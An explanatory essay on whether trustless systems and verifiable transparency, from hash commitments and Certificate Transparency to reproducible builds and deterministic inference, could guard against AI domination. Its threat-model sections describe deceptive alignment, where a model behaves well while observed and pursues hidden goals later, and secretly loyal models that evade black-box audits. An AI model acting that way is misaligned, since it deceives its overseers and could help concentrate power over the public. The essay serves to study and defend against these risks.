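# Trustless systems and verifiable transparency as safeguards against AI domination

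## What do trustless systems, verifiable transparency and AI domination mean?

A trustless system lets its users check for themselves that everyone has followed the rules, without relying on any single party's honesty. The best-known examples are Bitcoin and its successors, digital currencies that let strangers pay each other without a bank. Some researchers and technologists want to apply the same approach to AI. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and outsiders mostly have to take their word for what they have built and how they use it. Verifiable transparency means openness that outsiders can test against evidence. Its supporters hope it would let the rest of society notice an AI system slipping out of control, or a small group using AI to take power, in time to stop it.

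### Trust and the bank ledger

When Ana pays Ben fifty euros by bank transfer, the bank lowers her balance in its ledger and raises his. Both rely on the bank to record the payment once, to leave the record unchanged and not to invent balances for people it favors. Cryptographers call such an intermediary a trusted third party. "Trusted" means that customers cannot see whether the bank is acting in their interest and have to assume that it is.

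If every customer instead has a full copy of the ledger and sees each new entry as it arrives, Ben can look up the payment himself. Anyone can add up the balances to check whether money has appeared from nowhere, and if the bank rewrites an old entry, its copy will no longer match thousands of others. The bank can still try to cheat, but its customers can see what it does. When copies differ, customers need a way to settle which one is right. Blockchain designers set out to solve this problem with the help of short data fingerprints (hash commitments). Customers also lose privacy, because everyone can see everyone else's payments.

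Kasireddy (2019), in *What do we mean by “blockchains are trustless”?*, argues that a blockchain reduces the trust users must place in any single participant and spreads it over many, using economic incentives to keep them to the rules. She calls the word "trustless" ambiguous, confusing and inaccurate. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, described it in 2008 as a "system based on cryptographic proof instead of trust", which is an overstatement if taken literally.

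In an essay on trust models that appears in HackerNoon's *Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, defines trust as any assumption about how other people will behave. He measures it partly by how many people you need to behave as you expect. A bank's customers must rely on one party out of one. A ledger with a thousand independent keepers may need only a majority of them to be honest, and a published program may need just one competent reader who finds the flaw and reports it. All three still require some trust.

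Critics think even this understates the problem. Spode, in *Explore the Vitalki Buterin trust model*, replied to Buterin that such systems only redistribute trust. Many scholars agree. *Trust in blockchain-based systems*, a glossary entry in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, describes one camp of researchers who call the technology trust-free and another who find that users have merely moved their trust to software developers, the people running the network and new intermediaries such as currency exchanges. Jacobs (2020), in *How Implicit Assumptions on the Nature of Trust Shape the Understanding of the Blockchain Technology*, suspects that the two camps largely mean different things by "trust", which seems right about much of the disagreement. "Trustless" is still used to describe an aim. Blockworks' *Ethereum’s ‘Trustless Manifesto’ and the return to first principles* reports that Buterin,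 Yoav Weiss and Marissa Posner have urged developers to build on mathematics and consensus rather than on people or platforms. The term is most sensibly read as shorthand for needing less trust, or for trust spread over many parties.

Part of the dispute is substantive, and it matters for AI. Suppose a program on a blockchain pays a farmer automatically when it fails to rain. Somebody has to tell the program about the weather. According to the glossary entry, automatic contracts need trusted third parties in practice, for instance to supply facts from the outside world. The ledger can show that nobody has tampered with the weather report, but not that the report was true. Bitcoin mostly avoids this problem because a bitcoin balance is only an entry in the ledger. AI does not avoid it, because what people want to know about an AI system (what it can do, whose orders it follows) lies outside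 any ledger.

### Disclosure, auditability and verifiability

A current AI model is physically a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. Training adjusts the weights, using enormous amounts of data, until the model's responses score well on the developer's targets. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions. Both use compute, which means the calculations and the chips that perform them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. In any check, a prover makes a claim about its system and a verifier checks that claim. An AI company is usually the prover, with a customer, a regulator or a foreign government as the verifier. But the company becomes a verifier when it rents someone else's data centre and wants to know that nobody there is copying its weights.

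*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by several dozen researchers from companies, universities and research institutes, is an early and still useful explanation of why verifiable transparency matters. AI companies had by then published many ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could not tell whether the companies kept to them. The report points out that airline passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind airline safety rather than on the manufacturer's publicity. It asks for something similar in AI, built from verifiable claims. These are statements that are precise enough to be false and that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely to be true. This standard is deliberately weaker than mathematical proof. For example, "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified"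 could meet it, but "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" could hardly do so without being made more precise.

Brundage and colleagues were also concerned about competition, since a developer that cannot verify that its rivals are being careful has a reason to cut corners before they do. Their ten recommendations include outside auditing, sharing incident reports, secure chips and precise measurement of compute.

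Companies use the word "transparency" for several different things. One is disclosure, in which a company chooses what to tell the public. For example, it might announce that it tested a new model for its ability to help with weapons and found nothing alarming.

Suppose the company then lets an outside auditor read the test logs. The claim is now auditable, which helps because a competent auditor may notice that the company ran few tests or graded them leniently. But the auditor sees only the logs that the company hands over. If engineers ran forty tests and filed thirty-eight, or tested a safer version of the model than the one on sale, the logs could still look in order.

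To make the logs verifiable, the company has to supply evidence that they are complete and unaltered. It might give an outsider a fingerprint of each log when the test runs, and let the outsider compare the number of fingerprints with an independent record of how often the test machines ran. The auditor then no longer has to rely on the company's honesty about the logs, though she still has to rely on whoever kept the independent record.

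She also doesn't yet know whether the tests were any good. Brundage and colleagues borrow a method for this problem from engineers in aviation and nuclear power. It separates a claim ("this reactor is safe") from the evidence for it and from the argument that connects the two. An intact log is evidence, but the step from the log to "this model is safe" is an argument that needs its own defence.

### Two routes to AI domination

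AI domination is a situation in which an AI system, or a small group that controls AI systems, can impose its will on everyone else without effective check. The definition depends on what the dominating party *can* do, so a ruler who could do anything but happens to be mild still dominates. Political philosophers discuss this idea under the name of non-domination.

Domination in this sense is also narrower than the usual worry about concentrated power. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, groups the centralisation of power with unfairly shared benefits and growing inequality. A company with most of the market and great political influence may be a serious problem without dominating anyone in this sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment,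 and that anyone who predicts either must explain why the available means of correction would fail.

One route to domination is AI systems escaping human control, even though no person wants that outcome. Training might give a model goals that its developers never intended. If the model behaves well while observed and pursues those goals once nobody can stop it, researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming.

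On the other route, people use AI to seize or entrench power, and the AI may work exactly as they intend. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, but that sufficiently capable AI could replace them. The report estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company may command about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used its calculations as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker. The scenario assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Given such AI, the report warns about AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the strongest systems. *Preparing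 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that power could also become concentrated without a coup, because explosive economic growth could leave wealth in fewer hands. In the extreme, nearly all global power could end up with one country, company or person.

People disagree sharply about which route deserves attention. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the chains of reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, identifies eight speakers who hold that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, and that the danger to civilisation therefore comes from human misuse. One route can also lead to the other. Davidson and colleagues point out that a would-be ruler might stage a coup with AI systems that are only pretending to obey, and then lose power to them.

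The difference matters for transparency because outside checkers need records that a company's leaders control. Leaders generally have good reason to find out whether their model is scheming against them, so the checkers can expect some cooperation. If the leaders are the ones seizing power, they can withhold those records.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton, Draganov and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. From the outside, secret loyalties can look very much like scheming, since both involve a model acting on a hidden agenda. They belong to the human route because somebody deliberately gave the model that agenda, a point Forethought's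 *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* makes explicit in its summary of the paper. The same summary describes a range, from models that perform one fixed action on one trigger to models that continuously judge what would help their principal in any situation. Davidson and colleagues use the term "secret loyalties" only for the more flexible models at the latter end.

Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and that these loyalties evade black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs. They also cite a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The laboratory result is stronger evidence, because the deployed model's behaviour, though worrying, cannot by itself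 show that anyone intended it. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues still thought it very difficult to plant a sophisticated loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. They expected this to change once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, because one compromised generation could pass its loyalty to the next.

### Four conditions

The central argument for verifiable transparency as a safeguard goes like this. If outsiders can check what the builders and owners of powerful AI are doing, then nobody, human or machine, can accumulate dominating power unobserved, and society can step in before it is too late. For that to be true, four conditions have to hold:

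1. The check covers every system that matters.
2. Nobody can fake it.
3. What it measures bears on the danger.
4. Someone can act on what it reveals.

The argument fails if any one of them fails. Three out of four isn't a partial guarantee, though it may still be worth having, since an imperfect check can make cheating riskier and more expensive. The demand is also stiffer than it looks. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. (The figures are purely illustrative, and independence is doubtful: an executive who can hide a data centre can probably also dismiss an auditor.)

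Coverage is hard because the systems that matter most may never reach the public. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to keep the most dangerous capabilities internal, and note that companies already use models internally for months before release. Outsiders could have perfect evidence about a released model and still learn nothing from it about a stronger one kept inside the company. Total research transparency, a proposal to publish nearly all frontier AI research, is partly an attempt to close this gap.

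A prover that wants to fake its evidence has natural advantages. Davidson and colleagues argue that auditors may miss a secret loyalty because their AI tools are weaker than the company's or because the company withholds the model's internals and training data. The verifier can also be untrustworthy. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* observes that the only US agencies in a position to monitor models for secret loyalties are in the executive branch, which has great leverage over the AI companies and might want a loyal model. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists nation-states, insiders and, at moments of sudden technical advance, company executives among those who might corrupt a model. Hardly any potential verifier is above suspicion, which is the best reason to want checks that many mutually distrustful parties can run.

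The condition about measurement is the easiest to overlook, because a check can succeed completely without measuring what matters. A company might prove that it ran exactly the model it declared on the chips it declared, but if that model has a secret loyalty, it is still dangerous.

Someone also has to act on what verification reveals. Brundage and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the ability to verify claims would not be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and because governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Between states, no outside power enforces an arms-control treaty, so the parties rely mostly on the threat that if one stops complying, others will too. Within a country, a leader who is trying to seize power may remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that no leader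 can remove all of them alone, and that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they had a clear opportunity, which safeguards put in place early may prevent.

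## How can people check a system without trusting whoever runs it?

Cryptographers have spent decades working on one of the four conditions, that nobody can fake the check, mostly for purposes unrelated to AI, such as securing websites and payments. Their tools can show that nobody has changed a record since it was written and that everyone is looking at the same one.

### Hash commitments and Merkle trees

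A hash function is a calculation that turns any file, from a single word to the weights of an AI model, into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, which Bitcoin uses, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, even a slight change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

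Suppose a company wants to prove next year that it has not altered a test report it wrote today. It gives an inspector the report's fingerprint (a hash commitment) now and keeps the report itself. When the company hands the report over, the inspector fingerprints it herself and compares the two fingerprints. Until then she learns almost nothing about the contents, unless they are easy to guess. If the report were just the word "pass" or "fail", she could fingerprint both words and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the report before fingerprinting it.

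Handing over a separate fingerprint for each file becomes unwieldy when there are millions of files. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint remains, called the root. A toy version can be worked out by hand for a log of four payments, of 10, 25, 40 and 6 euros. It fingerprints each payment by multiplying it by 7 and keeping the last two digits. It combines two fingerprints by multiplying the left one by 3, adding the right one, and again keeping the last two digits.

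| What it covers | Calculation | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment 1 (10 euros) | 7 × 10 = 70 | 70 |
| Payment 2 (25 euros) | 7 × 25 = 175 | 75 |
| Payment 3 (40 euros) | 7 × 40 = 280 | 80 |
| Payment 4 (6 euros) | 7 × 6 = 42 | 42 |
| Payments 1 and 2 | 3 × 70 + 75 = 285 | 85 |
| Payments 3 and 4 | 3 × 80 + 42 = 282 | 82 |
| All four (the root) | 3 × 85 + 82 = 337 | 37 |

Ben knows only the root, 37, and wants proof that his payment of 25 euros is second in the log. The log's operator sends him two numbers, 70 and 82, which let him check this without seeing anyone else's payment. He computes his payment's fingerprint, 75, combines it with 70 to get 85, then combines that with 82 to get 37. If the operator had changed his payment to 95 euros, the same steps would have given 7 instead of 37.

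The toy function would not stop a cheating operator, who could swap in a payment of 125 euros unnoticed because it also has the fingerprint 75. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a replacement that has the same fingerprint.

Ben's proof needed one extra fingerprint for each level of the tree. Each level halves the number of fingerprints left, so 20 levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. To prove that one entry is among a million, the operator has to send about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. A billion entries require about 30 fingerprints.

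A similar check shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose three new payments arrive, with a combined fingerprint of 60. The new root is the last two digits of 3 × 37 + 60 = 171, which are 71. Anyone who kept the old root, 37, needs only the number 60 to confirm that the first four payments are still there, unaltered and in the same order. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines this consistency proof for logs of any size and shows that a log of a million entries never requires more than 21 fingerprints. A public record that offers both kinds of proof is called a transparency log.

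### Certificate Transparency

Transparency logs have had their longest and hardest test on the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that its encryption key belongs to that bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. A browser accepts certificates from many authorities, and any of them can vouch for any site. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) points out that one rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk.

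In the summer of 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves false certificates for Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and others. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the interim report of a security firm that DigiNotar called in, puts the number of false certificates at 531. Between 4 and 29 August, about 300,000 internet addresses, over 99% of them in Iran, encountered a false Google certificate. Prins concluded that the hackers probably wanted to intercept private communications there.

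DigiNotar had found and revoked some of the false certificates in July. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, DigiNotar did not immediately tell customers or the authorities. It also missed the most important certificate, which had left no trace in its records, so an auditor could have read its whole list of certificates without finding that one. The certificate came to light when a user in Iran wrote on a Google forum that the Chrome browser had warned them about it, and DigiNotar later went bankrupt.

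According to Cloudflare, the hack motivated Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that several organisations run independently. An authority submits each new certificate to some of these logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period. Website owners, or services acting for them, watch the logs for certificates they never asked for. Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs neither prevent nor detect false certificates, so detection depends on someone checking them.

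A dishonest authority would naturally prefer not to log its false certificates, which is why browsers enforce the rule. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires signed timestamps from two logs, or from three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days, and at least two different operators must run those logs. Chrome rejects publicly trusted certificates that fall short. A forger can therefore keep a certificate secret or use it against Chrome users, but not easily both. (A copy of Chrome that has not managed to update its list of logs for 70 days stops enforcing the rule, so coverage isn't quite complete.)

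On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, then a major security company, issued a preliminary certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Google found it in the logs. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg 2015) attributed it to an internal test at Symantec and reported no sign of danger to users. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 such test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi 2015) reported that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 certificates for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

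In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the logs and found about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities, containing words such as "test" or "example". In *Issue T*, Symantec said that 127 of them came from CrossCert, a partner that issued certificates on its behalf and whose managers had overridden the automatic warnings. CrossCert had passed its audits. Symantec said the auditors could not have caught these certificates because all of them fell outside the audited period. But it also found that the auditors had left some of CrossCert's operations out of their sample to save money, without saying so in their report.

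Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced that Chrome would stop accepting certificates from Symantec's old systems in stages, ending around October 2018. Symantec said it would sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a notice from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, confirms that the plan went ahead.

This is an impressive result for a public, searchable record, though it took three years. The penalty also depended on Google, which could impose it because it controls Chrome, a browser few websites can do without. People who hope for something similar in AI have to say who would have the power to enforce it.

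They also have to say who would read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Cloudflare runs a log and warns its customers about false certificates, but it overlooked these for a year and a half. It said that it had no alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and that it had left alerts off for some of its domains because its filters let through too many for staff to review. It then misjudged two reports from outsiders before a message on a public mailing list reached the right team. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, noted that day that three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse and called the detection lucky, because most programs that rely on the service do not require logging,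 so Fina could have left the certificates unlogged.

### Split views and witnesses

So far we have assumed that everyone compares their proofs with the same root. A dishonest operator could maintain two trees, a correct one for the public and one with an added false certificate for a single victim. Every proof would check out against its own tree. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) considers a government that controls a log and attacks one person in this way. Laurie and colleagues concede that such a split view would get around their checks, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, even though the system is meant to reduce that kind of trust.

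The victim could expose the fraud by comparing roots with anyone else. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, are strong evidence of cheating that anybody can verify. But according to *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), users hear only from the server they are trying to check, and a system that lets them all talk to one another is hard to build and does not scale.

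The usual solution is to appoint witnesses, which are independent organisations that remember the last root they saw from each log. Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking the consistency proof that connects it to the previous one. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposed attaching the witnesses' collective signature to each root, which would protect even a victim whose communications the attacker can block. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for witness signatures, lets users require a minimum number of witnesses before they accept a proof.

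Suppose there are five witnesses and every user accepts a root only if four of them have signed it. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the operator needs eight signatures, so at least three witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never does that, so the operator would have to corrupt at least three of the five.

Browsers do not yet rely on this as they rely on signed timestamps. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes Google's own monitor, which checks that logs are available, include what their operators promised and stay consistent. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026), a draft standard, would build public logging into the certificate itself, along with signatures from outside parties that check the log.

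### Reproducible builds

Logs can hold the fingerprints of programs as easily as those of certificates, but a fingerprint doesn't show whether a program matches its published source code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a tool called a compiler turns it into a file that a computer can run. Users normally receive only the finished file, and a company can ship one that differs from the code it published, even without knowing it. In an attack discovered in 2020, hackers slipped malicious code into network management software from SolarWinds, an American company, while the company's machines were compiling it. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a routine update. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers may have installed it.

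A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Ten strangers can then each compile the program, fingerprint the result and compare it with the official version. If their fingerprints match each other but not the official one, something went wrong at the company. Making a build reproducible takes a lot of work, because compilers tend to write the date, a folder name or an arbitrary ordering of files into their output, and developers have to remove these traces. The developers of Bitcoin's main software, the Tor Browser and the Debian operating system have spent years making their builds reproducible.

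Adding a transparency log prevents a developer from quietly sending one customer a special version, as long as the customer's device refuses any program the log does not list. Apple takes a related approach with the software on its AI servers. A matching fingerprint still shows only that the program came from the published source code. Someone has to read that code to check whether it does anything harmful.

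### How strangers agree on one record

A transparency log has an operator, even when others watch it closely. Bitcoin was meant to have none, which makes agreement much harder. Suppose Ana signs one payment sending a coin to Ben and another sending the same coin to Carla. Both signatures are genuine, so the participants have to agree on which payment came first. They can't give each account one vote, because Ana could open ten thousand accounts and outvote everyone else.

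Nakamoto's solution was to make voting require computing work. Participants called miners gather new payments into blocks. To add a block, a miner has to find a number that gives the block a fingerprint starting with a long run of zeros. The only way to find one is to try a vast number of candidates. The successful miner earns new coins and fees. Each block contains the previous block's fingerprint, so anyone who alters an old payment has to redo the work for that block and every later one. Everybody accepts the chain that took the most work to produce.

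If Ana wants to undo her payment to Ben, she has to mine a rival chain that overtakes the accepted one. Nakamoto showed that if she has a share q of the total mining power, honest miners have a larger share p = 1 − q, and she starts z blocks behind, her chance of ever catching up is (q/p)ᶻ. With 10% of the power and six blocks to make up, this is (1/9)⁶, or about one in 530,000. Nakamoto's full calculation, which also allows for blocks she mines in secret while Ben is waiting, gives about one in 4,000. With 40% of the power, the simple formula gives (2/3)⁶, or nearly 9%. With 50% or more, she is certain to catch up eventually, and waiting for more blocks no longer helps Ben.

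The guarantee therefore fails once someone controls half of the mining power. This has happened on smaller blockchains. In January 2019 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reported that someone had rewritten part of the history of Ethereum Classic and spent about $1.1 million worth of coins twice. Keeping every miner below half is not perfectly safe either. Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed in *Majority Is Not Enough* (2013) that miners with more than a third of the power can earn more than their fair share by temporarily withholding blocks, which gives others a reason to join them.

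Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake in 2022. Participants called validators put down a deposit (the stake) and vote in proportion to it, and a block becomes final once two thirds of the stake has voted for it. Two conflicting blocks can therefore both become final only if at least a third of the stake votes for both. Everyone can see these double votes, and the software destroys the deposits of those who cast them. An attacker with a third of the stake can also stop blocks from becoming final by refusing to vote, and one with two thirds can finalise any block the rules allow.

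As long as attackers stay below these thresholds and messages arrive in reasonable time, consensus guarantees that all honest participants agree on the same entries in the same order, that every entry obeys the software's rules, and that new valid entries get added. An attacker above the threshold can reverse its own recent payments and block other people's, but it still can't spend Ben's coins because it can't forge his signature.

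Most records that outsiders want about AI probably don't need consensus, which is worth the effort if no organisation can be allowed to run the record. If one can, a transparency log with independent witnesses offers much the same protection against tampering for far less effort.

### Where the trust goes

The objection that trust only moves elsewhere is older than blockchains. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the classic version of it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a compiler with a hidden addition that inserts a secret password of his whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. A careful reader of the compiler's source code would notice that, so Thompson made the compiler insert both additions whenever it compiles a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and the back door would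 survive in each new version without appearing in any source code. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Reproducible builds don't help here, since ten strangers who use the same corrupt compiler will all get the same corrupt file. David Wheeler gave a partial answer in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). You compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an unrelated source, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no back door, and the build is reproducible, the final file will match it exactly. The method works unless both compilers contain the same back door, so you still have to trust that two unrelated groups did not make the same secret change, but nothing more.

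Blockchain developers can put users at risk by mistake. In September 2018 Bitcoin's developers fixed a flaw that would have let a miner create coins out of nothing. The flaw had been in released versions for about a year, and apparently nobody had noticed it, even though anyone could read the code. Developers can also change the rules, as Ethereum's did in 2016 to reverse a large theft, but the change takes effect only if users install the new version.

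When a program depends on outside facts, as the farmer's rain insurance does, even an honest report may not be enough. In October 2022 a trader drove up the price of a thinly traded currency by buying it on several exchanges. Nobody had tampered with the record or the price feed, and Mango Markets, an automatic lending service, used the correct market price to value his holdings. It then let him borrow over 100 million dollars against them.

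People ordinarily rely on morals, reputation, laws and institutions as well as on technical security. In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology* (2019), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that blockchains shift much of that trust to cryptography, software, computers and networks. Users then have to trust these absolutely, because any of them may be a single point of failure, and if one fails there is nobody to appeal to. For example, someone who loses the key to a bitcoin wallet loses the money, because there is no equivalent of a bank that can help a customer who forgets a password.

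This criticism seems largely right about digital money, but it applies less to transparency logs, which give institutions evidence and leave the decisions to them. Symantec, for example, faced no automatic verdict and argued its case in public for months.

In *Blockchain as a Confidence Machine* (2020), Primavera De Filippi, Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers distinguish trust from confidence. Trust means knowingly making yourself vulnerable to someone who could let you down, while confidence means expecting a system to keep behaving predictably. They argue that a blockchain produces confidence through mathematics and incentives. But that confidence is justified only if the network is well governed, and for that users have to trust miners, developers and others they may never have thought about. The danger is that people who feel confident will stop asking who those others are.

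### Independent parties and shared failures

Supporters can accept nearly all of this and still reply that where the trust goes matters a great deal. Suppose a single witness has a 5% chance of turning dishonest or being hacked in a given year. A user who relies on that witness alone faces a risk of one in 20. If cheating the user requires three such witnesses to fail together, and their failures are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000, which is 400 times lower even though the witnesses are no more honest.

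Now suppose that all three witnesses run the same software, and that four of those five percentage points come from the chance that hackers find a flaw in it. That would compromise all three at once, so the risk of a joint failure is about 4%, or one in 25, which is hardly better than relying on one witness. Adding more witnesses that run the same software would not help, because the flaw would compromise them too. Even if the shared flaw accounted for just one percentage point, the risk could never drop below one in 100.

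Shared failures of this kind are common. DigiNotar kept its certificate systems on separate servers, but Prins found that they all belonged to one network domain, so one user name and a weak password opened them all. Bitcoin has many thousands of miners, yet in 2014 a single pool, GHash.io, briefly coordinated around half of the total mining power. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, recalls that when Chrome began to accept logs with a newer design, it still required a timestamp from at least one log of the older type, partly because the new programs were all untested and several might have failed at the same time.

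Software can also get the counting wrong. PT Security's *PT-2026-57022* (2026) describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking the origin of software. Users could require confirmation from several logs in case hackers took over one. The library didn't check that the confirmations came from different logs, so a single compromised log could supply them all. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834*, a copy of the same warning, adds that a related tool, Cosign, was unaffected because it requires only one confirmation.

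## Can a company prove which AI model it ran and how?

A published fingerprint of a model's weights doesn't show that the company used those weights to answer a particular question. Customers of a commercial AI service see only the text it returns, which could have come from any model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes the most ordinary way to cheat, in which a provider advertises one model and serves a smaller or more heavily quantised one to save money. (Quantising a model means rounding its weights to fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run and usually a little worse.) A malicious provider could tamper with a model and serve it to a few chosen customers.

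Suppose a company claims that an answer came from the unmodified model with the published fingerprint. To verify this, an outsider could rerun the model and compare the answers, rely on a signed statement from the hardware, or check a mathematical proof.

### Running the model again

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software either picks the one with the highest score or draws one at random, favouring high scores. A computer generates the random draws from a starting number called a seed, so they are easy to repeat if the company records the seed. But the company shouldn't choose the seed alone, because it could then try many seeds and keep the answer it liked best.

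The arithmetic is harder to repeat. Most AI models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps three digits can get either 100 or 101 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

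A GPU splits long sums among its many cores and then combines the partial results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that answers vary mainly because batch sizes change. A server processes many customers' requests together, and its software may split the sums differently when the batch is larger or smaller, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the service is. Engineers often blame cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the same multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same GPU, gave identical results every time.

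These differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too. Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

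The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A test that took 26 seconds with standard software at first took 55 seconds, then 42 after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

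*Interaction Models*, Thinking Machines Lab's announcement of a model designed to converse in real time, reports a much lower figure. The company wrote special GPU software to make the model compute exactly the same values in training as in use, and puts the overhead at less than 5% for the whole system. The announcement gives no details of how the company measured this, so the figure is best read as a skilled team's claim about its own model.

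vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) reports a higher overhead, 25%, for a similar match between training and use. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when a single request in a batch on a shared server needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to go through the slower software, and the server's output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding batches to a standard size so that servers can keep using most of their faster software.

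Factors other than batch size can also change a model's output. *Vosti* (2026) tested SGLang's deterministic mode and the equivalent in vLLM, another popular serving program, while changing settings such as how the server divided long prompts and whether it reused earlier work. In both programs, the scores failed to match. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that answers change with the number and version of the GPUs, so a second party may need the same hardware in the same arrangement to reproduce them.

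If a verifier can't repeat the model's run exactly, it can allow for small differences. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one such scheme, TOPLOC, which fingerprints features of the model's intermediate results so that a verifier who has the model can make an approximate, statistical check. But a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding errors may also let a lightly quantised copy of the model pass.

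The biggest drawback of re-execution is that the checker needs the weights and the customer's prompt. Anyone with enough GPUs can run an open-weight model, but a company with a secret model would have to hand over the weights, its most valuable property, and customers would have to share their conversations with a stranger. The checker also has to do about as much computing as the company did, unless it tests only a random sample of answers.

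### Secure enclaves and attestation

Attestation doesn't require the company to hand over its weights, because the verifier relies on the chip that runs the model instead of rerunning the model. A secure enclave is an area of a computer's hardware that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Confidential computing uses such hardware to protect data while a program is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects data only in storage and in transit, since a processor has to decrypt data before using it.

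The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When an enclave starts, the hardware fingerprints the software being loaded and signs the result. The signed statement includes a random number the customer has just sent, so the operator can't pass off an old statement as new. The customer's device checks the signature with the manufacturer's help and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that enclave can read it.

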